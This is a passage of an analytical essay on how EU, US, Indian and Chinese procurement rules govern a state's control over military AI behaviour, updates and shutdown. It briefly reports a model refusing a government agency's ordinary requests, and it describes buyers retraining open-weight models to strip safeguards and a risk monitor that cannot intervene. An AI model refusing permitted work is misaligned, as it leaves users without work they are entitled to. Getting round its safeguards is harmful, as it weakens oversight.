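# Domestic sourcing rules for military AI and the control of model behaviour

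## What a state may want to control in a military AI system

Domestic sourcing rules are conditions that a government attaches to the weapons, equipment and software it buys. They may require that a product come from the buyer's own country or an allied one, that a domestic company make it, or that the maker keep supplying it in wartime. Governments have several reasons for such rules, including jobs and control. If a state depends on a foreign supplier, that supplier or its government may have a say in whether and how a weapon works in a crisis.

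Governments wrote most of these rules for hardware, and they fit artificial intelligence (AI) awkwardly. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes military procurement as a cycle in which the military works out what it needs, turns that into technical requirements, finds and selects a supplier, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. For a large platform, the cycle can take decades. Planning for the F-35 fighter, for example, began in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Militaries seldom acquire AI as a separate item. It may come inside a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves several systems, and the supplier may replace that software many times while the platform stays the same.

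A state may want control over both a command-post assistant and the targeting software on a small drone, but it would have to control different things in each case. The assistant is a language model with access to a brigade's files. It summarises reports, which are too numerous for the brigade's officers to read, and proposes options for the commander. The US military is buying models for this sort of work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) covers agreements to put commercial models on classified networks, where officials want them to help combine data, follow the situation and support decisions. The drone's onboard software picks out vehicles in camera images and marks them as possible targets.

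### How a model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculations joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, which are set in training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network a vast amount of text and adjust its weights until it predicts well what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A large defence ministry could afford that, but it would also need the chips and the people. Pretraining produces a base model, which, as *From Tokens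 To Agents* (2026) explains, completes text and does not follow instructions. A base model given a patrol report and asked for a summary may continue the report instead.

Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's values, refusals and working style. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people rank the answers it gives, and adjust the weights towards the kind people prefer. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the experiment behind InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. People preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. For the largest models in that work, post-training used less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining, excluding the cost of the human rankings. The share has probably risen since, because developers now get more of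 their improvements from post-training. Even so, post-training determines what a model will refuse and takes much less computation than pretraining, so a buyer who holds the weights may be able to redo part of it. One later method let researchers retrain a model with 65 billion weights using less than 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

This stage depends on human judgement. The InstructGPT team relied on about 40 people, most of them English speakers, and acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect. Buyers also have views about what a model should decline to do. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on documents in which the US military sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". The request does not establish what the supplier delivered. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department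 of War* (2026) that it is not supplying models without safety training for classified work.

After training, the operator can still steer the model without changing its weights by using system instructions, which are text placed ahead of every user's request. These might tell the command-post assistant to cite the report behind each claim and to give no casualty figure without a source. Instructions can have a large but uneven effect. As Türkoğlu notes, InstructGPT produced fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request.

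The documents a model can look up have a similar influence. In one experiment that Türkoğlu describes, researchers connected a model to a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and asked it who led various countries. It was right 70 per cent of the time about the leaders of 2016 and 4 per cent about those of 2018. Swapping the copy changed the answers without any retraining. So the people who maintain the brigade's files also shape what the assistant tells the commander.

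Filters are separate programs around the model that check requests and answers. Some can block either, while others only monitor them. Claude Gov, the version of the Claude model that the American developer Anthropic makes for national security users, comes with a monitor that scores requests for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This account of the monitor comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms.

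The dispute was over terms in a usage policy, the part of a contract that says what a supplier's model may not be used for. Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not technically enforce it or directly see how the military used the model. An officer who made a forbidden request would have broken the agreement, but whether the model answered would have depended on its training.

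It can be hard for users to tell which layer is responsible for a model's behaviour. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the standard commercial model, which was not tailored for government, and Anthropic and its partners then arranged access suited to the agency's work. A buyer who wants to change a refusal first has to find out whether it comes from the weights, the instructions or a filter, because different parties may control each.

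The drone has fewer layers. Its recognition software is also a neural network, but one trained on images: early stages detect edges and simple shapes, and later ones combine these into objects. Its behaviour consists of what it marks, what it misses, and the confidence score it needs before marking anything. It has no conversation to steer and ordinarily nothing to refuse. Goussac and Boulanin want militaries to tell suppliers in advance what error rates and confidence thresholds they will accept, which for this sort of system comes close to specifying its behaviour.

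### Behaviour, updates and shutdown

A state can seek control over three things: how the system behaves, who can update it and who can stop it.

A model's behaviour is what it does and what it refuses to do. Nobody, including the developer, controls this completely. Language models can give answers their trainers did not intend, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use. A buyer therefore controls behaviour to the degree that it can specify what the system should do, test whether it does so, and correct it when it does not.

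Control over updates is control over who can change the system and when. The update channel is the route by which new versions of a model, its software or its data reach the user, together with the parties who can open or close that route. A state may sometimes want a fast update and sometimes want to hold one back. If an enemy fields a new vehicle, the drone needs new weights quickly. If a supplier releases a new version of the assistant a week before an operation, the staff may well prefer the one they know. According to the court's order, Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace the old one entirely, rather than patching it like ordinary software. Other developers fine-tune an existing model repeatedly or connect it to fresh databases. Whenever the weights change, the buyer's earlier tests were done on a different model from the one now in use.

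A state wants to be the only one able to shut down its own assistant or drone. The familiar fear is that a supplier or its government could use a kill switch to stop a delivered system remotely by direct command. A system can also stop because the supplier closes an account or lets a licence lapse, or it can keep running but lose its value. For example, a commander will trust a drone less each month if it recognises only last year's vehicles.

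A buyer can have one of these forms of control without the others. Which ones it has depends a good deal on how it obtains the model.

### Four ways of delivery

In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay in the supplier's own cloud, and the command post sends requests over a network. The supplier can replace the model, rewrite its own instructions to the model or tighten the filters. If it ends the service, the assistant stops working at once.

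A supplier can keep much of this position even in classified work. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon allows deployment only through the cloud, with safeguards that the company runs. It updates the programs that check for forbidden uses, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than they would be under a usage policy alone, and that seems technically right. The same features give the supplier leverage over the buyer, and when the buyer is a foreign ally, the supplier's own government may have leverage too.

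A government cloud is a set of data centres that a government runs itself or has approved for its data, often with a third company as operator. The Pentagon grades these clouds by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers controlled but unclassified information, level 6 covers classified data, and level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. A developer that supplies a model to a government cloud may hand over a copy and lose all access to it. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, describes this arrangement in its Bedrock service. Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon owns, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' requests.

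The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found much the same separation in the Pentagon's use of Claude. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment, and that the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it. If the developer leaves, the installed version can keep working, but the developer supplies no new versions. Bringing in a rival also takes time. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work after months of security testing. Because the developer loses access, the cloud operator also controls a great deal. An ally whose government cloud runs on an American company's service still depends on that company, even if the model comes from somewhere else.

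An air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks, also removes the operator's remote access. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the process. Hardware arrives in racks at the customer's site. Staff download the software on a connected machine, carry it across on a portable drive, and check that it is unaltered by comparing a checksum, a short code computed from the file. Updates arrive only this way, so the buyer can block an update by not loading it. The supplier cannot remotely stop or repair the assistant.

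Whether the buyer can also change the behaviour of an air-gapped model depends on the licence, on what the supplier handed over and on the buyer's own staff. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, remove most of the limits set by the licence and the supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two risks of these models: developers cannot recall them, and users can strip out their safeguards more easily. A defence ministry worried about its supplier may regard both as advantages. The US military and its contractors are strongly interested in models they can run offline and customise, according to *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a note by Georgetown University's research centre CSET on reporting by WIRED.

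The drone is an example of the fourth way, a small model inside a weapon. It may have to work without a radio link, and with far less computing power and electricity than a data centre offers. OpenAI says its cloud agreement cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would need the model to run on the device itself. Every drone therefore carries a copy of the weights, and an update means loading new software onto each one. Holding a copy helps the buyer less than it would with the assistant. An officer can steer a language model in plain words, whereas teaching the drone to recognise a new vehicle generally takes new images, the training software and access to the drone's code. If the manufacturer leaves, the drones can still fly, but their recognition software becomes outdated.

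| Way of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who can change the system | What happens if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | The supplier | The supplier; the buyer controls only its own instructions and documents | The service stops |
| Government cloud | The cloud operator or the government | The supplier offers new versions; the operator and the buyer decide whether to install them | The installed version can keep running, without successors |
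| Air-gapped system | The buyer | The buyer decides what enters; retraining depends on licence, access and skill | The model keeps running; the buyer must maintain it |
| Small model inside a weapon | The buyer, with a copy in every weapon | Whoever has the loading tools, the training data and the right to alter the software | The weapons keep working; recognition falls behind new targets |

Contract terms and technical locks can change any of these positions. For example, a licence key that expires on a set date would let a supplier stop a model on a machine the supplier cannot access.

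### The main kinds of procurement rule

Governments try to secure their position with six main kinds of rule. A content threshold requires a set share of a product's component cost to come from a named group of countries. An ownership test requires the supplier to be established in the named countries and bars anyone outside them from controlling it. An exclusion list bars officials from buying from particular suppliers or countries. The American supply chain risk designation has a similar effect for sensitive government systems. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in March 2026, and the California court found the designation unlawful that August.

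Other rules require promises from the seller. An offset is work, investment or technology that a foreign arms seller promises the buying country as a condition of the sale. A security-of-supply promise commits a supplier, or its government, to keep delivering goods, spares, software and services in a crisis or war. A rule may also require design authority, which is the legal right and technical ability to define, adapt and change a product's design without a foreign party's permission. For the command-post assistant, design authority would have to include the right and the means to retrain the model.

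## What the sourcing rules require and what they measure

The European Union sets its main sourcing rules for weapons as conditions of funding. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) created Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which lends member states up to €150 billion, mostly for arms they buy together. A second scheme, the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), has €1.5 billion to spend by the end of 2027. The European Parliament lists it as Regulation (EU) 2025/2643, published in December 2025. A ministry that buys a drone entirely with its own money does not have to meet the conditions of either scheme.

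### The 35 per cent cap

Under SAFE, components from outside the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may make up at most 35 per cent of the estimated cost of a product's components. The EDIP text agreed between the Council of the EU and the Parliament has the same cap, but treats Ukrainian parts as domestic only in certain cases. The cap is a share of the cost of components, not of the product's price, so the maker's profit does not affect the calculation.

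Suppose the drone from the previous section has €200,000 of components, of which €50,000, or 25 per cent, are foreign. Its recognition software is a foreign open-weight model that the maker downloaded for free, so the model adds nothing to either total and the drone passes. If the developer instead charged €40,000 for the model, and the fee counted as a component cost, the foreign components would come to €90,000 out of €240,000, or 37.5 per cent, and the drone would fail. The drone would use the same weights and mark the same vehicles in both cases.

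| How the maker obtains the model | Foreign components | All components | Foreign share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | €50,000 | €200,000 | 25% | Passes |
| €40,000 licence for each drone | €90,000 | €240,000 | 37.5% | Fails |
| €40,000 licence for a fleet of 100 drones | €50,400 | €200,400 | 25.1% | Passes |
| €40,000 licence for each drone, if software is not a component | €50,000 | €200,000 | 25% | Passes |
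| €40,000 for each drone to a European company that has retrained the foreign model, if the result counts as European | €50,000 | €240,000 | 20.8% | Passes |

With these figures, the drone fails the sourcing rule once the fee exceeds about €30,800. The oddest case is the last row, where a European company could retrain the foreign model slightly and sell it on, and the drone's foreign share would be lower than with the free download.

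Neither regulation defines "component", so it is unclear whether the fee counts. EDIP's preamble excludes raw materials and does not mention software. There is a fair argument that software counts, because EDIP defines defence products partly by reference to an EU list of military goods that includes a category for software. It would be strange if software could be a defence product but never a component of one. But an official working from an ordinary parts list could easily leave out a model that came with no invoice. SAFE's preamble says the Commission "could" issue guidance on the calculation but does not require it to. CMS's *The 35% rule and design authority* (2026), a law firm's guide to EDIP, tells companies to map where their components come from and calculate the ratio, but its only advice on what to leave out concerns raw materials.

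It is also hard to determine where a component comes from. EDIRPA, an earlier EU purchasing scheme, used the same cap but gave no method for calculating it, as Santopinto, a researcher at the French institute IRIS, pointed out in *The Involvement of Third-Country Entities in EU Defence Industrial Policies* (2025). He expected any figure for a single part to be highly uncertain, since parts may cross borders several times during production. A model's origin is even harder to determine. Developers in one country may have done the pretraining and a company in another the post-training, and neither regulation has a rule for deciding which country counts as the model's origin.

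Both regulations also set a stricter condition than the cap, barring any component from a country that "contravenes the security and defence interests" of the EU and its members. This applies whatever the component's value, so it could exclude even a free model, if a model counts as a component. Neither regulation lists these countries, and officials have yet to name them.

The cap may well keep more of the spending in Europe, which is its industrial purpose, but it does very little to control the drone's software. A maker that exceeds the cap can comply by renegotiating a fee, and the same people can still change the model or withhold the next version.

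### Design authority as the answer

European defence companies also objected to relying on a cost share, for reasons unrelated to AI. Santopinto explains that a weapon can be 65 per cent European by component cost while a foreign company owns the design and a factory in Europe builds it under licence. A few American parts may also be enough to bring it under ITAR, the US arms export regulations, so that its owners need the US government's permission to pass it on. The companies therefore asked the EU to limit EDIP funding to products with a European design authority.

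Santopinto distinguishes the holder of design authority from the prime contractor, the company that coordinates the work and delivers the result. Design authority combines ownership of the intellectual property with technical skill. A prime contractor may have no right to alter the technology it assembles, and a company can own the intellectual property without having engineers who can replace a part.

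The European Parliament backed the companies. Under the definition its committees proposed, the holder would need both the legal authority and the ability to decide on the product's design without foreign restrictions, "based on the necessary ownership of IP rights and mastery of technologies". The holder would also need the right to replace restricted components with unrestricted ones from the EU.

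Governments were divided. France wanted the strict version, partly because NATO countries had restricted how Ukraine could use the weapons they gave it, and partly to stop European money from strengthening foreign competitors. Supporters also doubted that American factories would deliver faster, since in a crisis they would supply American forces first. The Baltic and Central European states were mostly opposed, because they wanted weapons quickly from any available supplier and hoped that buying American would help keep American protection. They also suspected that the rule would chiefly benefit Western European industry. Italy and Sweden, whose companies work closely with British and American ones, were wary of Franco-German dominance. Poland preferred to build up its own industry by buying foreign technology along with the equipment, and Santopinto expects it to become more favourable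 to design authority once it has built up that industry.

SAFE reflects a compromise between these positions. It requires design authority only for its second category of products, which includes larger drones, air defence, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence. Ammunition, artillery, missiles and small drones (NATO class 1, broadly anything under 150 kilograms) are in the first category, where the cap applies but the design authority requirement does not. Santopinto finds it hard to justify putting missiles there, because they are complex weapons. The regulation also has no rule for a product that fits both categories, which matters for the invented drone. A ministry that buys recognition software on its own is buying artificial intelligence, in category two. If it buys the same software inside a small drone, the purchase appears to belong in category one.

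EDIP is stricter about design authority, which it requires for every product it funds. It may also pay a larger share of a joint purchase if the end product is free of foreign restrictions. Manufacturers of ammunition and missiles can temporarily qualify without design authority if they show a binding promise from the foreign party that they will obtain it by the end of 2033. CMS calls such a commitment from a foreign government unprecedented and advises companies to start restructuring now.

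### The design test applied to the drone

The final wording of both regulations is narrower than the Parliament's proposal and drops its references to owning the intellectual property and mastering the technology. Contractors must have "the ability to decide" on the definition, adaptation and evolution of the design, without restrictions imposed by outside countries or companies. This includes the legal authority to substitute or remove restricted components. EDIP's preamble describes the relevant obstacles as "legal or contractual limitations", which suggests that a company can comply without showing that it has the engineers or the data to make a change.

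Having the right to change a model is very different from being able to change it. Suppose the drone uses a free open-weight model whose licence allows anyone to modify it. No foreign party can forbid the maker to retrain or remove the model, so the drone probably passes, even if nobody at the company knows how to retrain it. The right is still useful, because the maker can hire people who know how. But until it does, the drone will not recognise a new type of enemy vehicle.

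The licensed version is less certain. If the foreign developer forbids changes to the weights, it restricts the adaptation of the design, so on a strict reading the drone fails. However, the wording about substituting or removing restricted components makes sense only if a product may contain some. On that reading, the drone passes as long as its maker is free to replace the model. A lawyer could argue for either reading. Under the more lenient one, a drone would pass even if its maker could not alter the model and had no other model available, because the maker would still have the right to replace it.

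SAFE's preamble refers to the armed forces' freedom in relation to the products, and EDIP's refers to using them "without limitations imposed by third countries", but the binding articles cover only decisions about design. If an American developer's usage policy forbids autonomous targeting but lets the maker change the software as it likes, the design test, on a plain reading, does not cover the restriction, because it applies to use. For the command-post assistant, usage terms could matter more than anything in the design.

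Design authority still comes closer than the cap to all three forms of control. It protects the contractor's right to retrain a model, which affects the model's behaviour, and to decide when a new version is installed. It should also allow the contractor to remove a kill switch, if its engineers can find it. These rights belong to the contractor, so the ministry has to secure its own rights in the purchase contract. Otherwise, it may need a domestic company's permission instead of a foreign one's.

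SAFE also has a less strict rule for "other products for defence purposes", which fall outside the EU's definition of defence products. Member states need only write "appropriate eligibility conditions" into the contracts for these products. An assistant that handles classified reports is probably a defence product, but a commercial model that a ministry buys for unclassified staff work may not be. In that case, the cap, the ownership test and the design requirement would not automatically apply.

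### Who has to pass the ownership test

SAFE requires contractors to have their legal base and executive management in the EU, Ukraine or one of the three associated countries, and no outside country or company may control them. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence, directly or through other companies. The facilities used for the contract must also be inside this area, unless none are readily available there. This could require European data centres for a model that runs in its supplier's own cloud.

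An exception allows a European subsidiary of a foreign company to take part if a member state has screened the foreign investment in it, or if it gives guarantees. These must show that the subsidiary's owner will not stop it from fulfilling the order and that no foreign party will gain access to classified information. The guarantees cover delivery but do not mention what happens to software after the customer has accepted it.

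The test also applies to subcontractors, but the regulation counts a supplier as one only if it provides a critical input with unique attributes, receives at least 15 per cent of the contract's value, and needs access to classified information. If the drone sells for €300,000, the developer that charges €40,000 for its model receives about 13 per cent and the developer of the free model receives nothing, so the test applies to neither. Yet either developer could have shaped everything the drone recognises. A developer that hands over finished weights may not need classified information, and would then be exempt whatever its share of the contract.

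EDIP's definition is narrower still because it leaves out suppliers, which it defines as companies that deliver components of their own design or production. A foreign laboratory selling a finished model seems to count as a supplier, whatever share of the money it receives. EDIP also allows funded companies to cooperate with foreign ones if this does not harm European security interests, but it will not pay for that cooperation. If a foreign parent owns the funded company, the guarantees go further than SAFE's and must show that the parent will not restrict the intellectual property or know-how the project needs.

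The European Defence Fund, which has paid for military research and development since 2021, applies the strictest test. According to Santopinto, a foreign-owned subsidiary is eligible only if the state where it is based vouches for it and ensures that the intellectual property, sensitive information and political control over the results, particularly over exports, stay within the EU; government screening of the investment is not enough. The test is stricter because research creates new intellectual property, whereas a purchasing scheme mostly buys products whose owners are already known. The United States and the United Kingdom lobbied unsuccessfully against these conditions in the late 2010s.

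If the Fund paid a European consortium to train the drone's recognition model, the Fund's rules would apply to the project's results, which should include the weights and the training methods. No purchasing rule in SAFE covers as much. But a consortium that started from a foreign open-weight model would own only what it had added.

### Supply in a crisis, and one limit on behaviour

In a declared supply crisis, EDIP lets the Commission order companies established in the EU to supply civilian goods that defence manufacturers need, once the member states concerned have agreed. For defence products, the Commission can only make requests, which companies may refuse. Companies in the EU must also report any order from a foreign government that gives other customers priority over them.

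These powers suit chips or explosives better than AI models. The definition of crisis-relevant products includes services critical to production, so a cloud service that a missile factory depends on might qualify. But the Commission cannot give orders to a developer in California, and an order to supply an existing model would not produce a better one.

EDIP also has one condition on how a weapon behaves. It will not fund lethal autonomous systems that operate outside a responsible chain of human command, or systems that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war. The condition sets no error rate for the drone, and the assistant could refuse half of the commander's questions without breaching it.

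### The proposed law on cloud services

An assistant that runs in a cloud depends on whoever operates the data centre. A separate EU law, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, would have public bodies assess the foreign dependencies of their cloud and AI services. The defence newsletter Großwald describes the proposal's four levels of assurance in *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Level 1 requires data to stay on infrastructure in the EU. Level 2 also requires demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU and openness about where the software comes from. Level 3 requires European ownership and control and sets criteria for staff, such as citizenship, although the Commission could recognise some foreign providers. Level 4 requires full control over the software supply chain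 and no foreign interference.

Großwald places defence in level 4. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law firm's summary, says only that defence processing "may" fall in a high level after member states and EU bodies have assessed the risk. The more cautious version seems safer because it allows a ministry to decide that its payroll system needs less protection than its targeting data.

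The proposed act deals more directly with shutdown than any of the other European rules. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, a foreign provider could be recognised only if its home government had no power to make it interrupt the service. The home government must also not stop the provider from offering its most advanced technology, a condition that is close to a rule about updates. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to be sure that nobody could activate a kill switch.

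The levels include no test of what a model refuses to do or how it ranks options for a commander. If the "software supply chain" does not include the weights of a model running in the cloud, a European provider could reach level 4 while hosting a foreign model. The drone would be largely outside the act because it runs its own copy of the weights without the cloud.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the proposal, according to the Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* page on BILL, a legislation tracker, lists the proposal at first reading in the Council, with its last recorded activity on 16 June 2026. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the levels to be one of the main points of dispute between the two institutions.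 Großwald singles out the clause on recognising foreign providers at level 3, which American cloud companies have an interest in widening.

The abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model, nine days after the Commission presented its package, may affect those negotiations. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, the suspension gave the sovereignty agenda new prominence. Some governments had already acted. In April 2026 the German armed forces ruled out the American company Palantir for a military cloud and AI project and began to look at European alternatives.

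### The United States: excluding suppliers and writing terms

The United States also has a content threshold. Under the Buy American Act of 1933 and its regulations, a manufactured product generally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost. The figure rises to 75 per cent in 2029. The regulations exempt commercial information technology, however, so the threshold has little bearing on a language model from a commercial developer. For goods from more than two dozen friendly countries, the Pentagon also waives the Act's preference for domestic products.

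For AI, Congress has preferred to name companies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to exclude from its systems AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Such a ban applies regardless of price, so it would cover a free download that falls below a cost threshold. It is weaker against models derived from DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and an American company can retrain them and sell the result under another name. To identify such a model, an official needs to know how the supplier made it, which the name on the contract will not show.

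Two older statutes allow officials to exclude a supplier that Congress has not named. 10 U.S.C. 3252 covers the military's national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert its design, operation or maintenance to spy on it, disrupt it or deny its use. 41 U.S.C. 4713 applies across the federal government to information technology and related goods. Its definition is similar but refers to "any person". Under this statute, the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond. The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" became important when the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic, an American company.

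As written, these definitions are broader than anything in the European regulations. An unwanted function concerns behaviour, subverted maintenance could include a corrupted update, and denial of use means shutdown. But the remedy is to exclude a company, either by refusing to buy from it or by telling a contractor to drop it as a subcontractor. Neither statute lets an official order a supplier to retrain a model, send a new version or keep a service running.

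In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The term lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's own policy. Under the memorandum, a main criterion for future purchases would also be whether a supplier could get its newest model into military use within 30 days of public release, although security testing had taken months for ChatGPT.

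The "any lawful use" term changes what an officer is allowed to ask, but not how the model answers, which still depends on its training. The European design test has roughly the opposite gap, since it protects the right to alter a product but does not address restrictions on use.

One American rule does address a model's values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about what is uncertain, and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these contract terms may have to pay for its system's removal. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not cover a classified command-post assistant. Neutrality is also hard to test, and guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies largely on the supplier's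 own documents, such as model descriptions and acceptable use policies.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, published a draft clause that would have required contractors to supply "American AI systems", allow the government to use them for any lawful purpose, and meet the neutrality standard. The drafters evidently did not expect American origin alone to determine a model's values, since they included the other two requirements.

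### India and China

India combines a cost share with a test of design. Its Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020 gives first preference to equipment that Indian companies have designed, developed and made, with at least 50 per cent Indian content by cost. Equipment made in India to a foreign design needs 60 per cent to qualify for the next category. An Indian-designed drone with a foreign recognition model could meet the Indian test, which concerns where a design came from, but fail the European one, which concerns who may change it.

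China's published rules cover civilian purchasing, because Chinese law leaves military procurement to separate regulations from the Central Military Commission. Since January 2026, products made in China have received a 20 per cent price advantage over competing foreign products in government tenders. The government will set the required share of Chinese components product by product, and for some products it will also require that key parts and key production steps be Chinese. That last condition improves on a percentage alone because it can single out a cheap part on which the rest of the product depends. It would cover a free AI model only if officials listed models as key parts.

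## Four views of what gives a state control

The rules differ because the people behind them disagree about what gives a state control. Suppose the brigade's assistant stops answering questions about enemy positions during a crisis. One official wishes the ministry had bought a domestic model, because the government could then order the supplier to restore it. Another wishes the ministry had kept a second model ready. A colleague who ran the purchase replies that the domestic model was far behind the American one, and that allies have to trust each other. The commander thinks no supplier should have had a say in whether the assistant answers. Each of these views has supporters among governments, companies and researchers, and there are good arguments for all four.

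### Buy at home or within the region

The case for buying at home rests on jurisdiction. A government can pass a law that binds a company on its territory and, in an emergency, order that company to keep working. If a foreign supplier's own government gives it orders that conflict with the buyer's, the supplier will probably obey its own government, which can prosecute its directors. A state that buys abroad therefore depends on both the company and the company's government.

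France has pressed this case hardest in the EU. Santopinto, who leans towards the French position, considers sovereignty over weapons the most important argument for it. He asks whether Europeans defending a Baltic state would first need American permission to use weapons that the EU had helped to pay for. Supporters of the French position also argue that each urgent purchase abroad takes money from European companies, which are then less able to fill the next urgent order.

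Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, applies the argument to AI. According to Guava News' *Mistral CEO* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, he told policymakers in Brussels in April 2026 that without AI in your systems "you actually don't have an army". He compared AI's importance to that of nuclear weapons and wanted European models so that no foreign adversary could turn off Europe's military systems.

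Mensch gave his reasons more fully that October in an essay, "Build or surrender". Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports his central claim that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, reports that he contrasts models with the internet, which runs on open protocols that nobody owns. When a model's owner withdraws a version, he argues, everyone who builds on it bears the consequences. Mensch says Europe has already let others own the platforms once, and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He thinks a state must be able to inspect the systems it uses, adapt them and count on still having them.

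Mensch thinks open-weight models solve only part of this problem. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. A ministry can download a copy of a model and keep it, but in his view a country that contributes nothing to these models has no say in what comes next, when it appears or under what licence.

His side gained an example in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off non-Americans from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order that cited national security. *Dependance Day*, a note from France's council on AI and digital affairs (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), describes the cut-off as a real case of the kill switch, although the council thinks a large-scale one is unlikely. Mensch stressed that nobody in Europe had made the decision and that the reasons for it were not European.

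French military purchasing already follows this view. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) describes a contract that opens Mistral's models, software and services to the armed forces and to affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The contract built on a cooperation agreement of March 2025, which the Ministère des Armées said was meant to secure leadership and technological sovereignty. The ministry also gets some of the technical control that others consider more important than origin, because Mistral said it would run the models on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune them on defence data.

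Britain has moved in the same direction. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a March 2026 directive in which the government classed AI as critical to national security and told departments to prioritise British suppliers.

The European Commission only partly agrees. Its proposed cloud law would keep foreign governments from interrupting sensitive services, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees more to gain from using the most advanced models than from building them. The Commission seems to care more about who runs the data centre than about who trained the model.

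Buying at home can also conflict with buying in the region. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* reported in October 2026 that France had failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control project involving Mistral and the French arms companies Thales and Safran. The shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries, but those judging the project had so far found it too typically French. For Polish or Dutch officials, a French supplier is still subject to another country's law.

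Supporters of this view allow for urgent needs. Santopinto suggests EDIP could pay for a foreign design when no European company offers an alternative, as long as the Commission also funds the development of a European one. He would rather meet the most urgent needs through separate, temporary schemes, because he fears that an exception made in a hurry would become permanent.

Mensch also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and is raising money to do it. Cornelißen points this out and adds that some of his opponents run businesses built on models they buy from others.

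### Hold the necessary powers and keep every model replaceable

Cornelißen agrees with much of Mensch's argument but would judge a buyer's independence by what it would cost to leave the supplier. He writes that to a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, although he considers the different legal framework a real advantage. He uses Mistral itself as an example. The company presented its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month, without naming a licence. The Next Web reported that the weights were released within the month, but until then European users had to wait for the supplier to decide, as they would have with an American company.

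Wei and Shu (2026) give the most developed version of this view in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define decision sovereignty as a state's capacity to keep authority over six elements of any decision that AI supports. The table applies their definition to the command-post assistant.

| Element | What the state controls | What this could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
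| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A model's summary may inform a patrol plan but not an air strike |
| Routing | Which model does which task, and which takes over if it fails | One model translates intercepted messages and another drafts options |
| Version | When to freeze, upgrade, roll back or substitute a model | The staff keep the current version until the operation ends |
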